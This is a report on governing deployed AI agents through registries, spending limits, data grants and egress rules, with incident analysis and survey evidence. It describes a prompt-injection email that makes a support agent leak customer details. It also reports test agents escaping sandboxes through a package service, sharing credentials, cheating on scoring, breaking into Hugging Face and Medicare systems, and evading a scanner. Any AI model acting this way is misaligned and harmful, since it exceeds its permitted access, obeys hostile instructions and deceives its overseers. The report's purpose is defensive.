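On Monday, an engineer updates the shop's egress rule and leaves it in audit-only mode, so the mail system records emails to forbidden recipients but doesn't block them. At 01:18 on Tuesday, a stranger's email arrives with hidden instructions. The agent follows them and saves a note to itself to copy every reply to an outside address. It starts a new run for each complaint but reads its notes every time. At 02:00, the engineer on duty gets an alert that 38 replies have gone to the same unknown address.

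1. **Finding the owner.** The mail log shows which credential sent the messages. The engineer looks it up in the registry and finds support-agent-01, its owner and her deputy. Neither answers the phone. The shop has decided in advance that the engineer on duty may suspend any agent without asking, because a mistaken stop only delays some replies. The owner will decide when the agent restarts.
2. **Stopping the agent.** The engineer changes its state in the registry to "suspended". The gateway checks the registry at every request, so it refuses the agent's next tool call. She also pauses the outgoing mail queue, which may hold messages that the agent has already handed over.
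3. **Revoking its access.** The registry entry points to the keys for the order database, payment provider and mail system. She revokes all three, along with any temporary credentials that sub-agents hold, and tries a lookup with the old database key to confirm that it fails.
4. **Establishing what it read and sent.** The database log shows that the agent has opened 41 customers' orders since 01:18. The sent mail shows 38 copied replies, each to a different customer. Those 38 customers' details have left the shop. The agent had read the other three orders but had not yet replied.

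The last step is quick because each run could read only one customer's order. If the agent had handled the whole night's complaints in one run, any reply might have contained details from earlier orders, and the engineer would have had to read all 38 replies. She still has to check the agent's saved notes for other customers' details and check the payment records for refunds that the attacker may have prompted.

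Whether an activity limit would have helped depends on what it counted. A cap on the number of different recipients would have counted the outside address once, however many copies it received. A cap on total emails would eventually have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked legitimate replies.

Restarting the agent would not fix the problem, because the next run would read the same note. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of an open-source personal assistant, describes a subtler version in which an attacker plants two harmless-looking instructions at different times. One tells the agent to gather financial data in one place, and the other tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. The case study advises organisations to change an agent's keys as soon as they notice anomalous behaviour and to rebuild the agent from a clean copy. The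 engineer should first save the notes and logs as evidence. She can then restore the notes from before 01:18, turn the egress rule back on, and send a test message to a forbidden address to check that the mail system blocks it.

### Audit and retirement

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. A reviewer who approves every refund in two seconds may not be reading the requests, but the agent may also be right every time. A shop could check whether the reviewer is paying attention by adding a few requests it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches.

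Auditors also need logs that the agent cannot alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They describe a payment that goes wrong after several agents each handle part of it, with the records split across separate logs. A shared reference number would let an auditor reconstruct the sequence, but someone would still have to decide whether the fault lay in the prompt, a limit or a person's approval.

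When the shop retires an agent, it needs the same list of keys as in an incident, and it needs people who can do the agent's work. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks, and then be unable to do the work when an agent fails. The support team should therefore keep answering some complaints itself, so that it is in practice on Tuesday morning, when the agent is still suspended.

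### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and unclear accountability. Their recommendations follow the stages of designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent.

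The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also ask organisations to consider whether an alternative, such as dropping a low-value process, would be less risky than an agent.

Much of the guidance concerns who may make which decisions. System designers or operators should determine when an action needs human approval, because an agent that makes this choice could exempt itself from approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agents that use the same model may well make the same mistake, so a fixed cap is probably a better safeguard for the shop than a second agent's approval.

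The introduction says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet later sections explain how to approve high-stakes actions and protect sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the support agent, which handles names and addresses and pays out money. The conclusion is less strict and advises organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expand gradually. The agencies also acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature, and they give no measurements of how well their recommendations work.

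### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It covers agents that an organisation builds or buys, and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts:

- Assess the risks and set limits before building anything.
- Make people accountable for what agents do.
- Apply technical controls, test them, and monitor agents after release.
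- Give users the information and training they need.

Under the framework, some risk will remain, and each organisation should decide whether it can tolerate that risk. The framework also covers customers, whom the Five Eyes guidance largely leaves out. The shop should tell Marie that she is dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if she disputes its decision.

The OpenClaw case study applies the framework to software that people can install themselves. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly, partly because it could read local files and work through chat applications straight away. By default, it has all the privileges of the person who installs it. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. Developers had fixed many of these, but people were still finding new ones.

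IMDA recommends giving OpenClaw its own accounts and access only to the files it needs, and running it on a separate device or cloud machine. Outgoing requests should pass through a proxy, a program that checks their destinations and limits their rate. The agent sends a placeholder for the key, which the proxy replaces, so an attacker who controls the agent never sees the real key. The off switch, outbound rules and logging should also be outside the agent's reach. Organisations should check where the logs go, because by default OpenClaw puts them in a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts.

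Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, contributed a case study about its own payroll agent. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the hardware, which does the calculations and gives the agent only reference numbers and reasons for flagged claims. The same hardware blocks and logs any action outside the authorisation.

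This set-up combines a budget with a data grant, and the agent can't leak salary data it doesn't receive. It could still approve a false expense claim within the limits. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and the case study gives no figures on blocked actions or errors.

### How the two documents differ

| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Keep a trusted registry, compare it with running agents and refuse any agent it omits | Issue and track every agent's identity and permissions from one central system |
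| Volume budget | Limit resource use and interrupt long-running tasks | Limit the rate of tool calls; consider approval for payments above a set amount |
| Data grant | Allow only the exact resources, operations and times needed; avoid sensitive tasks | Limit access by task and time, and never let a user grant more than the user's own rights |
| Egress rule | Consider human approval for outbound network traffic; adapt data-loss prevention to agents | Allow only approved tool servers; consider human approval before an agent sends messages |

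Both documents cover identity and access in much more detail than volume. Neither recommends a cap on the total an agent may pay out in a day, although Terminal 3 uses a similar cap. An organisation that followed every general recommendation could therefore still lose €20,000 in the courier strike through hundreds of small refunds made at an acceptable pace.

The documents also suggest human approval for actions that the support agent takes all day. The Five Eyes agencies list outbound network traffic among actions where mistakes can have serious consequences, and IMDA lists payments and messages among irreversible ones. Both leave room for judgement about which actions need approval. The shop can defend letting the agent act alone because of the €50 ceiling, the daily budget and the restriction to the customer's own address, and its case would be much weaker without them.

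Neither document is law. The Five Eyes guidance states that it is general material and not legal advice, and the Singapore framework calls itself a living document and invites corrections.

### NIST's work up to December 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed advice, but by mid-November it had not finished its main project on agent identity. The project began in February with NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre. It raises basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

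*Back to the Future*, an August NIST blog post (Fisher, 2026), argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, the post warns that when staff lend agents their own logins, it is hard to establish who did what. Like IMDA, the post warns about careless approval. One alternative it mentions is a "flight plan", in which someone approves the permitted range of actions in advance and software stops the agent if it strays. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines for online services generally on protecting access tokens from misuse.

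NIST set out ten principles on 27 October in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity of its own that leads back to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent's actions should go into a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle. It received more than 600 responses to the February paper and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as seeking comments, with a draft project description to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

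On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents. They include least privilege, network allowlists behind a monitored gateway, and drills. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

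An attacker's hidden instructions count as instructions under this definition, so the 02:00 leak would be an ordinary security incident. The mistaken refunds after the courier strike might qualify as a control incident. The distinction matters for later analysis and statistics, but the engineer can't know the cause when the alert arrives, and her first steps are the same either way.

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at a security company, objects that the practices neglect organisations harmed by other people's agents. He calls for an inventory, named owners and logs beyond the agent's reach. These would help only victims who can contact the operator, so the shop should also publish an address where outsiders can report its agent.

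### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its main duties for deployed systems on high-risk uses, so they would cover an agent that filters job applications for the shop but not normally the support agent. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which gives the text from before the summer 2026 amendments, sets out what an organisation using such a system must do:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
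- Monitor the system. If there is reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.
- Report serious incidents immediately to the provider and then to others, including the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the organisation controls them.
- Tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

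A registry can show who oversees the recruitment agent and give that person a way to suspend it, but not whether they are competent or have time to do the job. Article 26's condition about control over logs matters for bought software because the supplier may hold the logs. The shop should secure access to them in the contract, or it may satisfy the rule and still have no logs to investigate with. The article doesn't specifically require volume limits or outbound restrictions.

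These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. Organisations preparing for that date should work from the amended wording, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows alongside the original.

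The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the support agent because it handles customers' personal data. The law requires organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes and to keep no more than they need, and a good data grant helps them comply. As adopted in 2016, it also gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The shop would therefore have until 02:00 on Friday to report the leak. Because it keeps lookup logs, it could tell the regulator straight away that the leak affected 38 people. Without them, it might have to treat every customer as possibly affected.

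Data protection also limits how much the logs should hold. A log that records only order numbers exposes less if someone steals it, but the shop can't use it to check exactly which details the agent sent. The shop can keep order numbers in the general log and rely on the sent-mail archive for the contents, with tighter limits on who can open the archive.

### Unapproved tools, small firms and paper records

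Strict limits may drive staff to tools that the organisation doesn't control. If approval takes six weeks and building an agent on a laptop takes an afternoon, many employees will build their own. OpenClaw's popularity makes this plausible, since people liked its easy access to files and applications, which controls restrict. GovTech also found its first procedure for connecting outside tools too cumbersome. According to IMDA, GovTech dropped the requirement for complicated local set-ups and let assistants run some commands in isolation without asking each time.

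GovTech's experience shows that friction is a problem, but the case study contains no report of anyone turning to unapproved tools. The surveys that found unknown agents in most organisations don't show that strict rules caused them either. Some employees may not have known a rule existed.

The best reply is to make approval faster without loosening the limits. The pharmaceutical company MSD gives agents with little autonomy a lightweight review and saves its heavier checks for those that can do more. The shop could approve the laptop agent in a day under standard limits that let it read the support inbox, email only its owner and run for 30 days before renewal. Hidden instructions could make the agent's weekly summary wrong, but they could not make it send customers' details to a stranger. Employees who want agents with wider access would still have to wait, and some will try to avoid waiting,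 so the shop still needs to search for unregistered agents.

The full Five Eyes list is unrealistic for small firms because it includes cryptographic proofs before every privileged action, several independent monitoring systems and regular simulated attacks. A shop with one agent can get much of the protection from a one-page registry entry, a separate login, a refund cap at the payment provider and a mail rule that limits recipients. Some of these may already come with services it pays for. If the shop can't enforce even those limits, it should have staff send the replies the agent drafts, or use an ordinary returns form instead.

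Separating roles is harder for a small firm. The person who sets up the agent may also own it, approve its access and review its mistakes. An outside accountant could check a sample of refunds each month, but would probably not notice that the agent had access to more data than it needed. A supplier could manage the controls instead, although the firm would then depend on the supplier's honesty and competence.

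Larger organisations are at greater risk of keeping records only for auditors. A registry can be complete but list limits that differ from those in the actual services, and a committee can approve forms that nobody consults in an emergency. Testing can expose these problems, which more documentation won't fix. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the safeguards work, and an organisation can test its staff in a similar way. It could pick an agent at random one night, give the engineer on duty only a line from a log, and time how long she takes to find the agent's owner, suspend the agent, revoke its keys and list what it read and sent. The exercise would also show whether the listed owner has left or a key still works after she tries to revoke it.

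## What do recorded incidents show about the controls?

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to AI agents taking a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training at AI companies, which keep detailed transcripts of what their agents do. Ordinary businesses rarely have such records and rarely publish the ones they have. The test settings were unusual, so only some of the lessons apply to an agent like the shop's.

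### An indirect route to the internet

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a test, called ExploitGym, that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. They exploited flaws in the service to contact outside sites, and used it as a message board to share credentials and methods.

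The agents were looking for the test's answers, which they thought Hugging Face might hold. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised communication.

On 9 July, OpenAI's egress rule blocked an agent's direct attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then went through the package service. An allowlist therefore has to account for what each permitted service can reach, as the shop does when it checks recipients in its mail system.

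The agents' access to the package service was also too broad. Many of them shared one credential that OpenAI had issued for fetching packages, but it also let them leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. Restricting the agents' access was sensible, but it couldn't make up for other flaws in the service.

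Narrow permissions limited what one agent could do inside Hugging Face but did not stop the intrusion. The agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to one server and could use it to read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers.

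The case also offers some evidence about volume budgets. OpenAI ran the agents at several levels of reasoning effort, some far above what its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A tighter budget, or a way to give up on a task, would probably have reduced the misbehaviour. It would also have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do with a lot of time.

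On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it failed. Staff investigating the outage found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. A cap on requests could have prevented the outage, but unless the cap also alerted someone, staff would have lost the sign that led them to the account.

Staff traced the June alert to a particular test, which is what a registry is for, but they didn't fully know what the agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. This delay is *T* in the shop's bound on losses, and there was no limit on each action's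 harm to compensate for it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found credentials linking its agents to the attack only after an internal alert on 19 July. During the clean-up, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The package service had accepted these accounts as valid, so a registry protects an organisation only if agents can't add entries to it.

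OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections, including indirect ones, to approved destinations, and is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. It is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the people who made that estimate already knew what had happened.

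The main independent check is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research who worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. They studied the agents' behaviour, so the account of which security controls failed comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while their report gives a scope starting on 26 June, but both periods begin after the warning signs in May.

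### Internet access left open by mistake

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left them connected.

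The outbound restriction in this case existed only as a sentence in the prompt. That sentence made matters worse because it led the models to mistake the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The attacks were simple and exploited faults such as weak passwords, and the models did not need to break out of any containment.

In the most serious of the three incidents, four runs attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public package site's security software removed it. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's web application. A cap on the number of outside addresses an agent may contact would have interrupted that scan early, but it would not have protected the company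 whose website was the only target.

The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was not. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but warns that three incidents are too few to establish one. An organisation that left its network open would have depended on how its model reacted.

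The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic has promised to monitor transcripts more closely and check outside suppliers more strictly. It also says that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. The shop can do this with little effort by having its agent's computer attempt a forbidden connection before launch and after every change to the network settings.

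Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that conclusion, and the fact that one model continued after recognising a real target is some evidence against it. The cause matters less for the controls, because the simple attacks in these runs could not have reached the three organisations if the network had been closed as intended.

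### The Medicare statistics portal

The agents in these tests had instructions to attack something, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing ordinary research. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was using the agent.

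The website publishes aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When it rejected some of the agent's requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and opened internal files, credentials and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

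An allowlist of websites would have been a weak defence here, because the portal was a public source for the figures the agent needed and any sensible list would have included it. OpenAI could instead have limited what the agent could do on a permitted site, for example by ending the task when a site refused access. The Australian failure resembles an overly broad data grant, because a public reporting page gave access to files that the public was not supposed to see. OpenAI has added network restrictions and monitoring. The government took the portal offline, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform.

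Documents that the government released on 23 November show how long this took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
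| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |

OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email validating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told those affected sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. An identifier naming the agent's operator, like the one Chan and colleagues propose, could have shortened the later stages, but only if someone at the agency had noticed the agent's visit.

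The early accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI first said by email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but said in a public post later that month that the agent had. The reported number of Australian government websites involved rose from one to four, and then to at least five in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An organisation investigating its own agent should expect similar revisions and keep its logs until well after the first report.

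### Smaller failures in ordinary use

Everyday incidents tend to be smaller and less thoroughly documented. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

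Three of the four controls would have done little to prevent the removal. The assistant was using the right website, so an outbound restriction would not have blocked it. A single removal would not have exceeded any reasonable activity limit, and a registry entry would only have helped the gym find the assistant's owner afterwards. The missing control was a data permission limiting whose records the assistant could change. The gym's system was best placed to enforce it because it recorded which customer each booking belonged to.

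The same thing could happen in the shop if two customers wanted the last kettle in stock. An agent with permission to edit orders might cancel one customer's order to fill the other's. The support agent can't do this because its grant lets it read orders but not change them. ASD recommends that a person review an agent's actions where they may affect other users, which would have given the gym customer a chance to object. ASD's notice relies on a report by ABC News and does not explain the technical cause or what the gym changed, so the case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence for any particular remedy.

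OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. In one case, it took a series of steps to get around a scanner and told its user what it was doing. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

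OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. The case supports the argument by Kaptein and colleagues that a gateway's decisions need to depend on what an agent has already done.

The most useful records of runaway spending are still the overruns that Khan collected from public software projects. Unlike the intrusions, these overruns needed no security flaw, and a hard spending limit would have stopped most of them at a known amount.

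### What carries over from tests to deployment

The settings differ in ways that affect how often agents misbehave.

| | Tests and training at AI companies | An ordinary deployment such as the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sometimes to break into a system; some tasks may be impossible | Routine work that the agent can hand to a person |
| Safeguards | Some switched off to measure a model's full ability | The provider's usual safeguards, plus whatever the organisation adds |
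| Time to work | Sometimes far more than a product allows | Usually limited by cost |
| Hostile content | Not the main cause of these incidents | Any stranger can send the agent an email |
| Records | Detailed transcripts that staff can search later | Often incomplete, or held by a supplier |

The rate of misbehavior in these tests is weak evidence of how often agents would misbehave in the shop. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions from its products. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, on one test, and customers don't always turn on every optional safeguard.

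The weaknesses in the controls are more likely to carry over to other settings, such as a shop, because they did not depend on why the agent acted. A shared credential gives an agent too much access whether it is cheating on a test or following a customer's hidden instructions. So does an open network connection, and an alert does not help in either case if staff dismiss it.

Most support agents today probably won't discover unknown flaws in professional software, so the Hugging Face case is a poor guide to the risk they pose. But the attacks Anthropic found used basic techniques, and Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". The Medicare agent also had a harmless task, so instructions to attack something can't explain what it did. Deployed agents face an additional danger from prompt injection, which lets outsiders supply a harmful goal, as the EchoLeak attack showed.

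Ordinary businesses may take longer to notice a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic found old incidents by searching their transcripts. Information Age reports that in the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The shop can't do that, but it has far fewer actions to examine. It can search its logs for refused lookups, new recipients and unusual refunds, if it has kept them and the supplier shares the logs it holds.

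### Why incidents cannot give a rate

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving both the number of incidents and the number of runs examined. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But this rate is specific to one collection of cybersecurity tests, and it depends on how many tests had an open connection and how many attacks the reviewers recognised. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a support agent will leak a customer's address.

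The number of incidents involving deployed agents is unknown. Neither the two organisations that Anthropic reached nor the agency behind the Medicare portal had noticed the intrusions. An agent that sends one address to the wrong person may leave no trace that anyone recognises. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, most of which have had little public discussion.

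Companies also choose what to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing and deployment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

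Public collections of incidents can't fill the gap. According to the AI Incident Database, the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers its cases from news reports, which will cover a breach of a government website but not a duplicate refund. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish an industry pattern.

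These records include almost no cases in which a control worked. When the shop's mail system blocks 40 messages to a stranger, the attempts are logged but don't make the news. This makes controls look less effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies run similar agents and 900 of them have an egress rule. Without the rule, 10% of companies would have a leak each year, and the rule prevents four out of five leaks. The 900 companies would have 18 leaks and the other 100 would have 10. The rule would have been in place and failed in 18 of the 28 incidents, or 64%, even though it prevented most leaks at the companies that had it.

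Incidents are better evidence of how a control can fail. To work that out, investigators need to know which safeguards were active. According to The Decoder, this is one of the basic facts METR wants independent investigations to establish. The table rates each inference by how clearly the records show what the control did and whether anything else could explain the outcome.

| Case | Control concerned | Inference | Strength |
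|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: indirect internet access | Egress rule | The rule must also cover routes through permitted services | Strong: OpenAI records both the refusal and the detour |
| Hugging Face: shared credential | Data grant | Access for fetching packages should not allow agents to leave messages | Moderate: removing the credential did not stop the agents for long |
| Hugging Face: long runs and an outage | Volume budget | Tighter limits would have reduced misbehaviour | Moderate: longer runs went wrong more often, but nobody tested a cap |
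| Hugging Face: alerts without a shutdown | Agent registry | Tracing an agent is not enough unless someone stops it | Strong on the delay; weak on what a better registry would have changed |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Egress rule | Organisations must test a network restriction before relying on it | Strong: the restriction was absent and the attacks needed the internet |
| Medicare portal | Egress rule and data grant | A list of permitted sites does not limit what an agent does on them | Moderate: the main facts agree, but early accounts changed |
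| Gym booking | Data grant | An agent should be able to change only its own user's records | Weak: the notice relies on a news report |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Checks at the gateway | Checking steps separately can miss a forbidden sequence | Moderate: a clear example, known only from OpenAI |
| Khan's spending overruns | Volume budget | A hard limit would contain losses from repeated retries | Moderate: many separate reports, but no comparison with capped agents |

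## Is there evidence that the controls reduce harm?

When the shop's agent leaked 38 customers' details, the shop had an egress rule. An engineer had left it in audit-only mode, so it blocked nothing. "We have an egress rule" was true, but it was the weakest of four claims that people make about a control:

- It is present: someone has written the rule or bought the software.
- It is enforced: software refuses actions that break the rule.
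- It stops a particular fault in a test.
- It lowers harm in use: organisations and their customers lose less than they would have without it.

Evidence that a control stops attacks in tests and evidence that it reduces harm in use have to be gathered separately. A control that stops every attack in a test may prevent little harm in use if those attacks are rare, or if staff switch it off because it blocks too many legitimate replies.

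The table shows some of the best evidence for each control. The figures for data grants in use come from *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report. A blank cell means there appears to be no published evidence about agents.

| Control | Present | Enforced | Stops a fault in a test | Lowers harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | 21% of organisations have a real-time registry or inventory | | | |
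| Volume budget | | | A locked counter kept parallel agents within budget in every run (Khan) | |
| Data grant | 68% of organisations review agents' permissions | 11% automatically block actions outside an agent's scope | Successful attacks fell from 33.2% to 0% (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | An association in one vendor's survey |
| Egress rule | | | Successful attacks fell from 16–42% to 0% (Zhou and colleagues) | |

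The enforcement column is nearly as empty as the harm column. The 11% somewhat understates enforcement, because another 38% of organisations require a person's approval when an agent exceeds its scope. The nearest figure for outbound restrictions covers monitoring, which doesn't necessarily involve restricting traffic. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium in which 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end.

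Existing registries can be incomplete or inaccurate. *Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a US Government Accountability Office review of 20 federal agencies' AI inventories, which found gaps or inaccuracies in 15 of them.

Simulations can't fill the last column. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) models an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Its finding about layered controls holds when every coefficient changes by up to 25%, but the paper describes those coefficients as "judgments, not estimates", so the strength of each control in the model is an assumption.

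### Surveys of agent incidents

According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organisations have unknown AI agents and 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year. The figures come from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

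The 82% is the share of organisations that had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and half of them had done so more than once. This figure depends on how hard organisations look for agents as well as on how many unknown agents they have. A company that never looks would truthfully report none, so improving its registry could move it from the 18% into the 82%.

The incident figure has similar problems. Respondents reported data exposure (61%), disruption to operations (43%) and financial losses (35%), and none reported no material impact. Security teams usually deal with many minor events for each serious one, so respondents may have left out the minor ones, or the survey's wording may have led them to focus on incidents with consequences.

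The 418 respondents were probably volunteers, so the 65% may be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample, which would be about 4.6 percentage points. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, a recruitment page that appears to belong to this survey, offered a prize draw for answering about 29 questions in five minutes. That leaves roughly ten seconds per question, too little time to check a year's incident records. People who had dealt with a rogue agent may also have been more likely to take part.

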